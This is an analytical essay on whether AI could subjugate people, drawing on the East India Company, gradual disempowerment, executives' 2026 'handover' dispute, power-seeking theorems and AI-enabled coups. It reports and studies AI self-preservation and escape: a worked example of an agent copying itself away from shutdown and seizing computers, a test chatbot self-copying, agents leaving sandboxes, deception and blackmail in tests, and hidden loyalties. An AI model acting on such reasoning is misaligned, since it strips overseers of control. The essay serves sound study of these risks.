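In a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017, the novelist Charles Stross called companies "very old, very slow AIs". Writers on AI risk often use Bostrom's example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which ends up turning everything into paperclips, including people. Stross thought companies already pursued money in a somewhat similar way. A company can't survive without revenue, so companies with very different products all pursue it, much as instrumental convergence predicts. Governments create regulators to restrain companies, which then try to influence the regulators.

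David Runciman, a political theorist who taught at Cambridge, made the fullest case in *The Handover* (2023). On his account, people built states and corporations to do what individuals cannot, such as keeping promises over a very long time. In 2015, for example, the British Treasury finished repaying a set of bonds, some of which refinanced debts from the eighteenth century. The British state was still repaying the money long after the original lenders had died.

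Runciman calls the rise of modern states and companies the first singularity, borrowing the futurists' word for the moment when AI changes human life beyond recognition. This first singularity made people far richer and longer-lived, but it also put them under organisations that have no conscience and could send millions of them to the trenches. He therefore thinks that asking whether machines will be for us or against us overlooks the important question of what states and companies will become once they have AI.

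These writers argue persuasively that we live among powerful artificial agents. Whether those agents have subjugated us depends a lot on which people we mean. North Koreans cannot end the rule they live under. New Zealanders can vote their government out, but they can't vote to live without a state, and almost no habitable land is left without one. People can usually leave an employer, but it is much harder to live without dealing with any company. "Subjugation" seems too strong a word for how most people in democracies live, though it fits how people lived in Bengal in 1770, under the East India Company.

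### A company that governed India

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. For a century and a half it mostly traded, from fortified ports and with the permission of Indian rulers. It lost badly when it went to war with the Mughal empire in the 1680s.

A century after its founding, the East India Company had 35 permanent staff in its London head office. In June 1757 Robert Clive, who commanded the Company's troops in Bengal, defeated the province's ruler at Plassey. He had about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, and a secret agreement with the ruler's own general. In 1765, after another victory, the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. This gave a trading company tax revenue from perhaps 20 million people, and it spent much of the money on goods for export and soldiers for further conquests. William Dalrymple's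 history *The Anarchy* (2019) puts the Company's army in 1803 at about 200,000 men, twice the size of Britain's.

The rains failed in Bengal in 1769, and the famine that followed killed at least a million people. Older estimates run as high as ten million. The East India Company went on collecting the land tax, and its governor, Warren Hastings, later reported that revenue in 1771 had been higher than in 1768, even though he believed that a third of the inhabitants had died. Shareholders wanted dividends, directors wanted remittances, and collectors wanted to send in what the directors expected. None of this required anyone in London to want Bengalis to starve. The famine is one of the best historical examples of what Stross had in mind, a large organisation pursuing a numerical target while the people under it die.

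Parliament took 85 years to end the Company's rule. Parliament first had a real opportunity in 1772, when the Company could not pay its debts and asked for a loan. It lent the Company £1.4 million in exchange for some supervision. In 1784 it set up a government board to oversee the Company and declared schemes of conquest in India "repugnant to the wish, the honour and policy of this nation". The Company's governors conquered much of the rest of India anyway. In 1813 Parliament took away the Company's monopoly of trade with India, and in 1833 it closed the trading business. After that the Company only governed, though shareholders still owned it. In 1857 a large part of the Company's Indian army rebelled, along with much of northern India. The next year Parliament transferred the Company's territories to the Crown.

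Parliament could do this because the Company depended on it for its charter, for the Royal Navy and, at the worst moment, for cash. But ending the Company's rule did not free Indians, because the British state then governed them until 1947. It is also hard to say who had subjugated them. One can describe the Company as an artificial agent that escaped its makers' control, or as a device that let some British people get rich from Indian taxes. The second description fits Clive better, since he went home with one of the largest fortunes in Britain. Either way, the Company needed an enormous number of Indians to serve as soldiers, keep accounts and collect taxes, and its rule ended when enough of the soldiers refused to serve.

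### Harari on legal persons

In January 2026 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told the World Economic Forum in Davos why he thinks AI is different (transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). He said the law already treats some non-humans as persons. Alphabet, Google's parent company, can open a bank account and sue you. New Zealand has recognised rivers as legal persons, and India has recognised certain gods. But until now, he said, this was "just legal fiction", because human trustees decided when a god sued and human executives decided when Alphabet bought a company.

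Harari added that AI systems can make decisions by themselves and will soon be able to run a bank account, a lawsuit or a whole corporation with no human executives, shareholders or trustees. He asked the leaders in the room whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons, and what they would do if the United States recognised millions of them first. He also imagined AI systems inventing financial devices too complex for anyone to regulate. He compared people in that situation to horses, which can see one human hand coins to another but can't understand that they have been sold.

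Harari is a little too quick to say that humans decide for companies. In the dam example, humans cast every vote but reached a decision that no human wanted. He is right, though, that a company's decisions have to go through people who can refuse, leak or resign. The collectors in Bengal, for example, could have stopped collecting. A corporation run entirely by AI systems would have no such people.

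Legal personhood might matter less than he suggests, since an AI system could own property through a human front man. Some lawyers see a use for it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a special kind of corporation for AI agents, the "A-corp", partly so that there is someone to hold liable when an agent does harm. One objection is that successful A-corps would accumulate resources until AIs controlled much of the economy. *How to Count AIs* replies that the profits from automating human labour will go somewhere in any case, and that governments could share them out, for instance through a basic income. That assumes governments would still be able and willing to do so.

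### Why companies are not superintelligent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to write about AI risk, has another objection to calling companies slow AIs. He argues that companies are not superintelligent, however large they grow, because they cannot combine many ordinary minds into one much better mind. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, won a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move and took advice from strong young players. A company can design an airliner, which no engineer could do alone, because the work divides into parts. But on a problem that one person has to understand as a whole, a company does about as well as its best employee, and usually more slowly.

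People often outwit companies. Journalists expose them, rivals undercut them and lawyers tie them up in court, and all of these people think at the same speed as the company's own staff. Nobody knows whether these methods would work against AI systems that thought much faster and better than any journalist or lawyer, so having survived corporations is not a good reason to feel safe from AI.

An organisation can subjugate people without being superintelligent. The East India Company's clerks were no cleverer than the bankers of Bengal, but the Company had a disciplined army, steady credit and a divided opponent. Its lack of superior intelligence may help explain why other people could eventually take the power back.

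### Losing influence without a revolt

If organisations have been tolerable masters mainly because they need people, they may become less tolerable when they no longer do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops this worry in detail. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve human wants fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought. The second cause is easy to overlook because it has always been present.

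A consumer can buy coffee because thousands of people gain from growing, shipping and brewing it, and because the consumer has earned some money. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI does the work, that income no longer goes mainly to workers, and they lose power as consumers. Firms that keep people in charge of decisions lose out to firms that let AI decide. Firms and individuals also stop investing in skills that machines seem likely to acquire, which speeds up the change. People might still live comfortably on investments or state benefits while most economic activity served AI systems. In a worse case, AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and they struggle to afford necessities.

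In the past, an idea that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them. That limit on culture disappears if AI systems can create, spread and consume ideas by themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the small early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in other models' training data, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out something like Sydney in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduced it easily.

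States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave them reasons to educate people and grant them rights. Relying on people also limited repression, because police and soldiers may refuse orders. A government with tax revenue from automated production and an automated security force would have neither those reasons nor that limit on repression. The closest existing comparison is the "rentier state", which lives on oil or similar income instead of taxing its citizens and so has less need to listen to them.

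Using one system to correct another can make things worse. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it solves the economic problem by making people dependent on the state, just when the state has stopped depending on them. Nobody has to plot this, because ministers, managers and customers can each do what seems sensible to them until people have no influence left.

The evidence from oil states is not solid enough to support the argument. Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic, and Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), who followed countries over many decades, found that on the whole it did not. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and still is. Perhaps strong institutions can survive a government's financial independence from its citizens. But even the richest oil states have needed human police, so no one has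 yet seen what happens when a government can do without people's labor as well.

### Would everyone lose power?

Many critics accept that most people might lose influence but deny that everyone would. According to *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, income that no longer goes to workers will go to the owners of capital, who are human. Governments could tax any wages that AI systems earned. It is hard to see how the few dozen people who run the United States, China and the leading AI companies would lose control if their AI systems were loyal and honest. The author guesses that disempowerment of all humans despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

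In the LessWrong discussion headed *Gradual disempowerment*, one commenter wanted a believable story in which shareholders, dictators and corrupt politicians all lose out as well. The commenter asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues to AI gods. A co-author of the paper replied that the assumption about AI rights was the most likely to fail first. If AI systems can own things, income no longer has to end up with humans, and Harari's question about legal persons becomes urgent. Kulveit and colleagues also note that English landowners owned most of what was valuable when the industrial revolution began, but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

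Honest AI advisers might not be enough either, because people don't always want advice. Another commenter suggested a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI system that faithfully serves an unwise person's wishes will not supply the missing wisdom. If that person's strongest wish is to avoid making trouble, the AI may help them do that. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* tries to give the most plausible version of the story and finds it more convincing than expected. In that version, about twenty AI companies compete, customers prefer flattering systems to truthful ones, and ideologies emerge to justify all this.

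On balance, the critics seem right that a small group of powerful people is more likely to end up in control than no one is, though the difference may be small for everyone outside that group.

A different complaint is that the story leaves out politics. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that these scenarios contain feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down, as if societies would slide towards disaster without serious opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it. There is already some sign of opposition. In a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey, 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community.

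Resistance works best while the people resisting are still useful. A strike, for example, hurts an employer who needs the strikers. Jedlička's objection is therefore strong for the early stages, when people can still withhold work, votes and building permits, but much weaker later. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi expects people to voluntarily hand over ever more power even if engineers solve alignment. The post also doubts that humans would survive for long afterwards, though extinction is a further step that needs a separate argument.

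### The dispute of November 2026

Some people in the field think that handing over power would be good if the AI were good enough. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* calls humans selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and says it could be a grave mistake not to give control to aligned AI. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports that the influential blogger Scott Alexander has written that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Others are only resigned to the idea, such as someone building AI at a large lab who told Teslo that rule by AI was not his preferred outcome but was better than everyone dying.

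Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, calls this resignation the "silent consensus". In an October lecture at Harvard, he urged his audience to reject it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He said people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

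The argument became public on 25 November, when Mills (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that a common view inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Her sources said that some employees thought people would, and in many cases should, hand over authority once it was safe. She also cited an old company slide, made public through a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine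 human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*) and compared it to autocracy, which he said would be unacceptable even if it were more efficient (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished governing from doing a job, and said that letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish could save lives. Still, he would slow or stop some uses to protect jobs or to keep AI from building its successors without enough supervision. He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios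 reporting on AI and free will*).

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also called a handover a "terrible idea" a week earlier. According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), he warned that control could pass to AI by accident as well as by design. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes him as calling on 30 November for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people, which neither of the others had proposed in this exchange. The limits could rise as people became more capable and more confident in safety measures. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, also wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI.

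Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Summarising his essay in *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, Kanchwala writes that Wang worried superintelligence could push research ahead faster than people could understand or monitor it. Wang wanted the industry to build technology that gives people more power to act.

All three men say that people should stay in charge. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thinks support for a handover is a fair inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Executives' private views are hard to establish, and every company here has commercial reasons to sound reassuring.

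A bigger difficulty is that all three companies sell automation, so they need to distinguish governing from doing a job. The distinction is clear enough when AI drives a car, but much less clear when it does the work of a tax office, a police force or the staff who draft a minister's bills, because a government consists largely of such jobs. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a country could automate these jobs one at a time, with a good reason each time, without ever voting on whether AI should govern.

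### Can people consent to subjugation?

Even if a large majority freely voted for rule by AI, the result could still be subjugation, because subjugation depends on whether the ruled can end the rule, not on how it began. Parliament renewed the East India Company's charter for twenty years at a time and could decline to renew it, so the Company remained subordinate to Parliament despite the power it had been given. The Indians it ruled had no such choice. Similarly, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it. By that standard, people could delegate a great deal to AI without being permanently disempowered, as long as they could take it back.

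Hobbes held that a promise made out of fear is still binding, even a promise to a conqueror, and that subjects owe obedience for as long as the ruler can protect them. On that view, people who accepted an AI ruler because they feared extinction would have consented, and would have no grounds for complaint while it kept them safe.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because the sale uses his freedom to abolish his freedom. In the same book, he wrote that despotism is a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aims at their improvement. Mill had worked for the East India Company for 35 years and had drafted its petition against being abolished. His argument about slavery is a strong one against irrevocably handing power to AI. His exception is a warning about how easily clever people decide that others are unfit to govern themselves,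 and anyone who thinks a wiser AI should rule us for our own good is applying to all of humanity the reasoning that Mill applied to Indians.

The voters would also be choosing for people not yet born, who cannot consent. Teslo asks how most people now alive would give their consent, when the discussion is largely confined to a few companies and their friends.

Denmark tried something like this with a human ruler. In 1660 and 1661, after a ruinous war and with troops in Copenhagen, representatives of the nobles, clergy and townspeople gave King Frederick III hereditary and absolute power. The agreement had no procedure for revoking that power. Absolute rule lasted until March 1848, when revolutions were spreading across Europe and a large crowd marched on the palace. Frederick VII, who still needed Danish soldiers, officials and taxpayers, agreed to give it up.

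## The case that people will rule through AI, and AI will not rule people

Many sceptics expect people to rule through AI, much as the kings of Denmark ruled through soldiers and officials and remained sovereign. They think some person or organisation will own the machines and give the orders, however capable the machines become. Some argue that machines have no wish to rule. Others care less about what machines want, because they think power stays with whoever builds, buys and deploys them.

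### Intelligence without ambition

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, has argued for years that people who fear AI rule confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, his 2019 Scientific American article with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, argues that intelligence helps an agent reach a goal but doesn't supply the goal. Our ancestors were often violent primates who used their wits to rise within the group, so we tend to assume that intelligence and ambition go together. But female Asian elephants are very intelligent and live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males, who compete for mates, fight. Zador and LeCun concluded that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They also argued that AI systems have no survival instinct because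 they never went through natural selection, and that even in a world war between robot armies, the robots would "remain under our command".

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker made much the same case in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), where he wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He gave women as an example of an advanced intelligence that evolved without the urge to conquer. He also thought that the usual disaster story contradicts itself. It assumes engineers who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge of the world without testing it, and a machine that can rearrange matter but can't work out what its makers meant. His point about testing is good, but his point about the machine is weaker, because understanding its makers' intentions would not make the machine care about them.

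Neither man has changed his mind. LeCun, who has left Meta and founded the company AMI Labs, said around the start of October 2026 that he had "zero concerns" about recent incidents in which AI agents got out of test environments and into other organisations' computers (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He said the agents had done what people asked of them and the test environments were leaky. Later that month, 박 (2026) reported from Seoul, in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, that LeCun had called an AI takeover science fiction. He said that AI improves gradually in many separate fields, so no all-powerful system could suddenly appear and rule us.

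In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker accepts that AI has real dangers but thinks that talk of doom may do more harm than good. Scott Alexander called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). Pinker returned to the distinction between AI safety and AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (November 2026).

LeCun and Zador's argument would be much weaker if AI systems went through something like natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that they will, because companies will keep and copy the systems that do best in competition, and those may be selfish ones. *The Selfish Machine* replies that this is closer to domestication, because people can select AI systems for obedience, much as they turned wolves into dogs by choosing which animals to breed. But the paper accepts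 that AI systems would be dangerous if they "went feral" and began to reproduce without human supervision.

The elephants are good evidence about rank within a species, but weak evidence about how one species treats another. People endangered gorillas to get timber and farmland, not to outrank them. So showing that AI lacks a male primate's ambition for rank doesn't show that it won't take control.

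### Power as a means

The reply to LeCun and Pinker is that a machine may seek power because power helps with its other goals, a thesis called instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Bostrom developed it and listed what most agents would want: survival, unchanged goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

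Suppose a museum gives an AI agent twelve months to catalogue old letters. The agent can catalogue 1,000 a month, and it values only the number it finishes. The museum has a 25% chance of running out of money after the first month and switching the agent off.

If the agent just does its job, it catalogues 1,000 letters in the first month and has a 75% chance of cataloguing another 11,000, for an average of 9,250. If it instead spends the first month copying itself to a computer that the museum can't reach, it catalogues 11,000 for certain. If it then also spends the second month taking over another computer, it works at double speed for the remaining ten months and catalogues 20,000. Suppose the museum foresaw some of this and built in a penalty for escaping, which the agent weighs as a loss of 3,000 letters.

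| Plan | Letters expected | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Get on with the job | 9,250 | 9,250 |
| Escape first | 11,000 | 8,000 |
| Escape, then take another computer | 20,000 | 17,000 |

The penalty stops the simple escape but not the more ambitious one. To stop both, it would have to be worth more than 10,750 letters and grow with whatever the agent could gain by breaking the rules. The calculation doesn't depend on the letters, so the result would be the same for an agent that designed vaccines or sent junk mail.

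The example also shows when the argument fails. Without a penalty, simple escape is worthwhile only if the chance of being switched off, multiplied by the number of months left after the first, is greater than one. At 25%, an agent with a job of five months or less would have no reason to escape. An agent that cares only about finishing this week's task has much less use for power than one with a plan for the next decade, so Ngo's premise about long-term, large-scale goals matters a great deal.

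In a public exchange in 2019, Russell put a similar case to LeCun, in which a robot sent to fetch coffee would disable anyone who might switch it off before it had done so. LeCun answered that engineers would have to be extraordinarily stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that they could add new safeguards whenever it misbehaved, much as education and laws correct people. LeCun doesn't really deny that power is useful to machines with goals, but he expects engineers to set the penalty high enough and to notice in time if they haven't, which in the museum example would mean before the end of the first month.

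A machine may also get its single-mindedness from the people who instruct it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) describes a test in which a chatbot appeared to copy itself to another server to avoid being shut down. Its instructions were to promote renewable energy at all costs because nothing else mattered, and a planted email described the shutdown and a way it might copy itself. Asked about the test, Hinton gave Omohundro's argument that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set itself subgoals will realise it needs to survive. LeCun could say that the people running the test had given the machine its drive, and both men would be right. People do write instructions like that, though usually with less at stake.

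### What the theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of the idea into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They used a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions in which an agent moves between situations, each of which carries a reward.

Suppose an agent can either move to a position called Off, where it must stay forever, or enter a corridor and settle permanently in one of three rooms. Off and each room carry a random reward. All four are equally likely to have the highest reward, so an agent that plays perfectly and cares about the long run will avoid Off three times out of four. If the corridor has 99 rooms, it will avoid Off 99 times out of 100. Turner and colleagues define the power of a position, roughly, as the best result an agent can get from there, averaged over many possible goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0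 and 1, Off has a power of 1/2, the corridor with three rooms has 3/4, and the corridor with 99 rooms has 0.99.

The general theorem applies to any goal, without assuming random rewards. A goal's rewards can be shuffled among the positions in every possible way, and each shuffle gives a new goal. If the options that follow one move include a copy of the options that follow another, the first move is better for at least as many of these goals as the second. Being switched off usually leaves an agent with one option, so staying on is better for most goals, counted this way.

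The theorem applies to an agent that fully observes its environment, makes optimal decisions, and values the distant future almost as much as the present. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli proved similar results in 2022 for many imperfect ways of making decisions, so the decisions don't have to be optimal. The bigger problem is that the theorem counts possible goals without measuring how likely an AI system is to have each one. Companies train systems towards particular goals, and a company that wants a system to accept being switched off is deliberately looking for one of the exceptions. Turner has since warned against using the theorem as evidence about systems produced by real training.

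In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked what a rational agent would do if its desires were random. He found that such an agent leans towards choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires as they are, and give it more choices later. He found no such leaning towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that his results only weakly support the case for catastrophe.

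David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, objects in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) to the step from seeking some power to seeking enough to disempower humanity. Money is useful in almost any career, but very few people rob a bank to get it. The agent in Turner's corridor keeps itself switched on, but the corridor contains no one else it could subjugate.

Thorstad seems to be right about the theorems. They show that it is often useful to keep one's options open, which few people doubted, but they can't show how far a real system would go. However, most people refrain from robbing banks partly because they would probably get caught and partly because they think it's wrong. A superintelligent system might not get caught, so much would depend on whether it had the equivalent of a conscience.

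### How single-minded would it be?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, is much more confident. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), which the institute updated in December 2025, makes these claims:

- AI will not stop at the human level.
- Superintelligent AI is very likely to behave as if it pursues goals.
- Those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones.
- Building superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.
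- A sufficiently aggressive response by governments could still prevent the catastrophe.

For the first claim, MIRI points to Go, where computer programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best in about a year. It adds that the birth canal limited the size of human brains, whereas engineers can often expand a computer by connecting more chips. For the second, it argues that solving a long and difficult problem is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, since the solver has to keep finding ways around obstacles. On this view, a machine can pursue goals without evolved instincts, as a chess program does when it stubbornly defends its queen.

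MIRI expects human extinction, not subjugation, if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods. It therefore disagrees with LeCun about the danger, but its view doesn't support the idea that machines would govern us.

Amodei takes a middle position in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He rejects the view that AI can no more rebel than a robot vacuum cleaner can, because AI systems have already deceived, cheated and blackmailed in tests. But he thinks pessimists mistake a tidy argument about incentives for proof. They assume that an AI system will pursue one narrow goal with total consistency, whereas the systems his company studies pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and personalities from their training texts. He still worries that one of those personalities could be paranoid, violent or fond of power, or that a system might conclude from those texts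 that people deserve to die for what they have done to animals.

Amodei sells AI systems, so he has a commercial interest in people believing that AI is dangerous enough to need careful companies and safe enough to buy. His objection to the tidy argument is still reasonable. The museum's agent was easy to predict only because it valued nothing except letters. A system with many conflicting motives is harder to predict, and some of those motives might restrain it.

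Surveys do not settle whether AI will rule people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that 40% of AI researchers in a 2023 survey saw at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. It also quotes a review from the same year, in which Rose Hadshar found it hard to be very confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

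### Power stays with the owners

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more than intelligence. They therefore think the debate should start with power rather than with the goals of machines. In their view, humans owe their power to engines, medicines and computers as well as to their brains, and AI will be another such tool if people choose to keep it that way.

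Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control partly because new technology spreads slowly. Factory owners gained little from electricity for decades, until they rebuilt their factories around many small motors instead of just replacing the steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor think hospitals, courts and power companies will adopt AI at least as slowly, because mistakes there can do serious harm and regulators oversee them. That would leave time to develop ways of controlling AI systems, such as audits, constant monitoring, limits on what a system can access, and circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of supervising AI. They also think companies would not put a system in charge of anything important until it had proved reliable on smaller jobs, where a system that took its instructions too literally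 would already have failed.

A dishonest system might pass those smaller tests on purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an important engineering problem, but they don't explain how engineers would solve it for a system cleverer than themselves. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with the *AI 2027* forecasters, whose scenario has superintelligent AI taking over within a few years. The two groups agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if somebody built and deployed it soon. They also agreed that alignment remains unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems. So their remaining disagreement is largely about whether and when such AI will arrive.

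Some industries have adopted AI faster than factories adopted electricity. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei notes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Those companies are not typical, and a court or a hospital may well take decades to adopt AI as widely, but someone trying to seize power would not need hospitals to be automated first.

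Other critics think that fear of rule by AI protects the people who already rule. James O'Sullivan of University College Cork, writing in Noema, treats the prophecy of superintelligence as a form of politics that suits the small technology elite making it (*The Politics of Superintelligence*, 2025). *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the existential-risk thesis mainly an ideological distraction from the concentration of computing power and from surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from data about people's behaviour, and says that a speculative financial bubble has inflated the thesis. Lennard argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while technology executives get very rich.

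Executives may well benefit from presenting themselves as guardians of a dangerous technology. But LeCun told Forlini that warnings of extinction are the worst marketing campaign imaginable, so the sceptics don't agree on who benefits. A warning can also be true even if it benefits the person giving it. These critics do show that a handful of people already have an unusual amount of power over AI. Amodei, one of those people, accepts this. Fortune (2026) quotes him as "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that he said had happened almost overnight and almost by accident.

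In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) also raises a fear that many sceptics share, that some people will use AI to oppress and kill others. He hopes that other, equally powerful AI systems would help defend us against a hostile one. There is much less reason for that hope if the danger comes from the people who control the most powerful systems.

### A ruler without helpers

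In 1741 the Scottish philosopher David Hume pointed out that even a despot depends on opinion. He wrote that a sultan of Egypt could drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but had to lead his mamluks, the slave soldiers who kept him in power, "like men, by their opinion". Depending on such people limits what a ruler can do, because they may refuse orders. In August 1991, for example, Soviet commandos helped end a coup within three days by refusing to storm the Russian parliament building.

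Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how AI could remove this limit. Forethought is a research group that studies how societies might cope with very advanced AI. Its report considers systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as weapon design, strategic planning and hacking, and identifies three ways these systems would make a coup easier, even in an established democracy.

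A head of state could use openly loyal AI to seize power. For example, a government threatened by a rival might rush to buy robot soldiers, and the head of state might insist that they obey the commander-in-chief. If the makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, some will carry out an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused. Once AI also does the work of civil servants and power-station engineers, a general strike would not shut down the government or the power supply, and the new ruler could dismiss even the people who helped with the coup.

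The head of an AI company could replace most of the staff with obedient AI systems and order them to build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to the one after. Years later, the army could buy robots that pass every inspection and then turn on the government. Researchers have built small demonstrations of AI systems that hide a goal until they can act on it, though nobody has used such a system on a real army.

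A few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI systems for themselves and use them to design weapons without human engineers who might talk to a journalist, or to hack the army's robots. They wouldn't need to control the whole army, since plotters have succeeded with a few battalions when they could keep the rest from intervening.

Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and might one day cost less than $1. Today's robots are far from able to replace an army, and all three routes depend on AI far more capable than existed when Forethought published. Forethought makes a strong case about what would follow from such AI but offers much less evidence about when, or whether, governments would give it weapons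 without proper safeguards.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei fears the same change. He ranks the danger from the Chinese Communist Party highest, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, then other autocracies with large data centres, and then AI companies, his own included. He thinks nuclear weapons might not deter a conqueror, because powerful AI might find the submarines that carry them, or take over countries so gradually that there is never an obvious moment to respond. Even a stable balance between several powers might not help ordinary people, because each government could still use AI to repress its own population.

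In June 2026 he proposed that autonomous weapons should be subject to courts and legislatures as well as commanders, perhaps with a judge able to shut them off, and that governments should ban their use at home. He cited the East India Company as a reason to limit companies too. Forethought recommends buying military AI from several independent suppliers, auditing systems for hidden loyalties, and never letting one person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. These safeguards would work best if governments adopted them before any leader saw a clear chance to seize power, because a leader who already sees one has a reason to remove them.

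Amodei also wants democracies to build powerful military AI so that autocracies don't get it first, which creates the instrument he fears. Rendall and colleagues object to this kind of reasoning in their paper on an AI race between the United States and China. They warn that a rival might win, the race might start a war, or everyone might lose control of AI. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had earlier proposed that America stay well ahead, partly to prevent lasting totalitarian rule. Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could lead to dictatorship in America itself. They see little sign that China is racing towards superintelligence yet, and worry that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

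### Whose rule would it be?

If a president or chief executive ruled through obedient machines, most people might be fully subjugated, but their ruler would be human. On Pettit's account, domination depends on whose will can interfere in our choices, and a robot that only ever followed its owner's orders would add no will of its own. AI would be the new form of intelligence that made this rule possible, much as gunpowder and the telegraph helped earlier rulers.

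Human rule through AI could still be worse than any earlier tyranny, because a ruler with a loyal machine army would be the first who didn't need anyone else. A person would be in charge, as in the past, but the old ways of resisting would no longer work.

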